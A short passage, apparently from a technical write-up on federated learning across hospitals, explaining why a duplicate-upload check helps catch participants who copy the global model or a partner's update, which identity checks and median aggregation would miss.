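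A duplicate check is still useful. A licensed hospital can return the global model with a little noise, or copy a partner's upload, and neither the identity check nor the median would catch it. Because the identity check ties each account to a different institution, the likely explanations for two matching uploads are copying, cooperation or shared patients, and the operator knows which two hospitals to ask.
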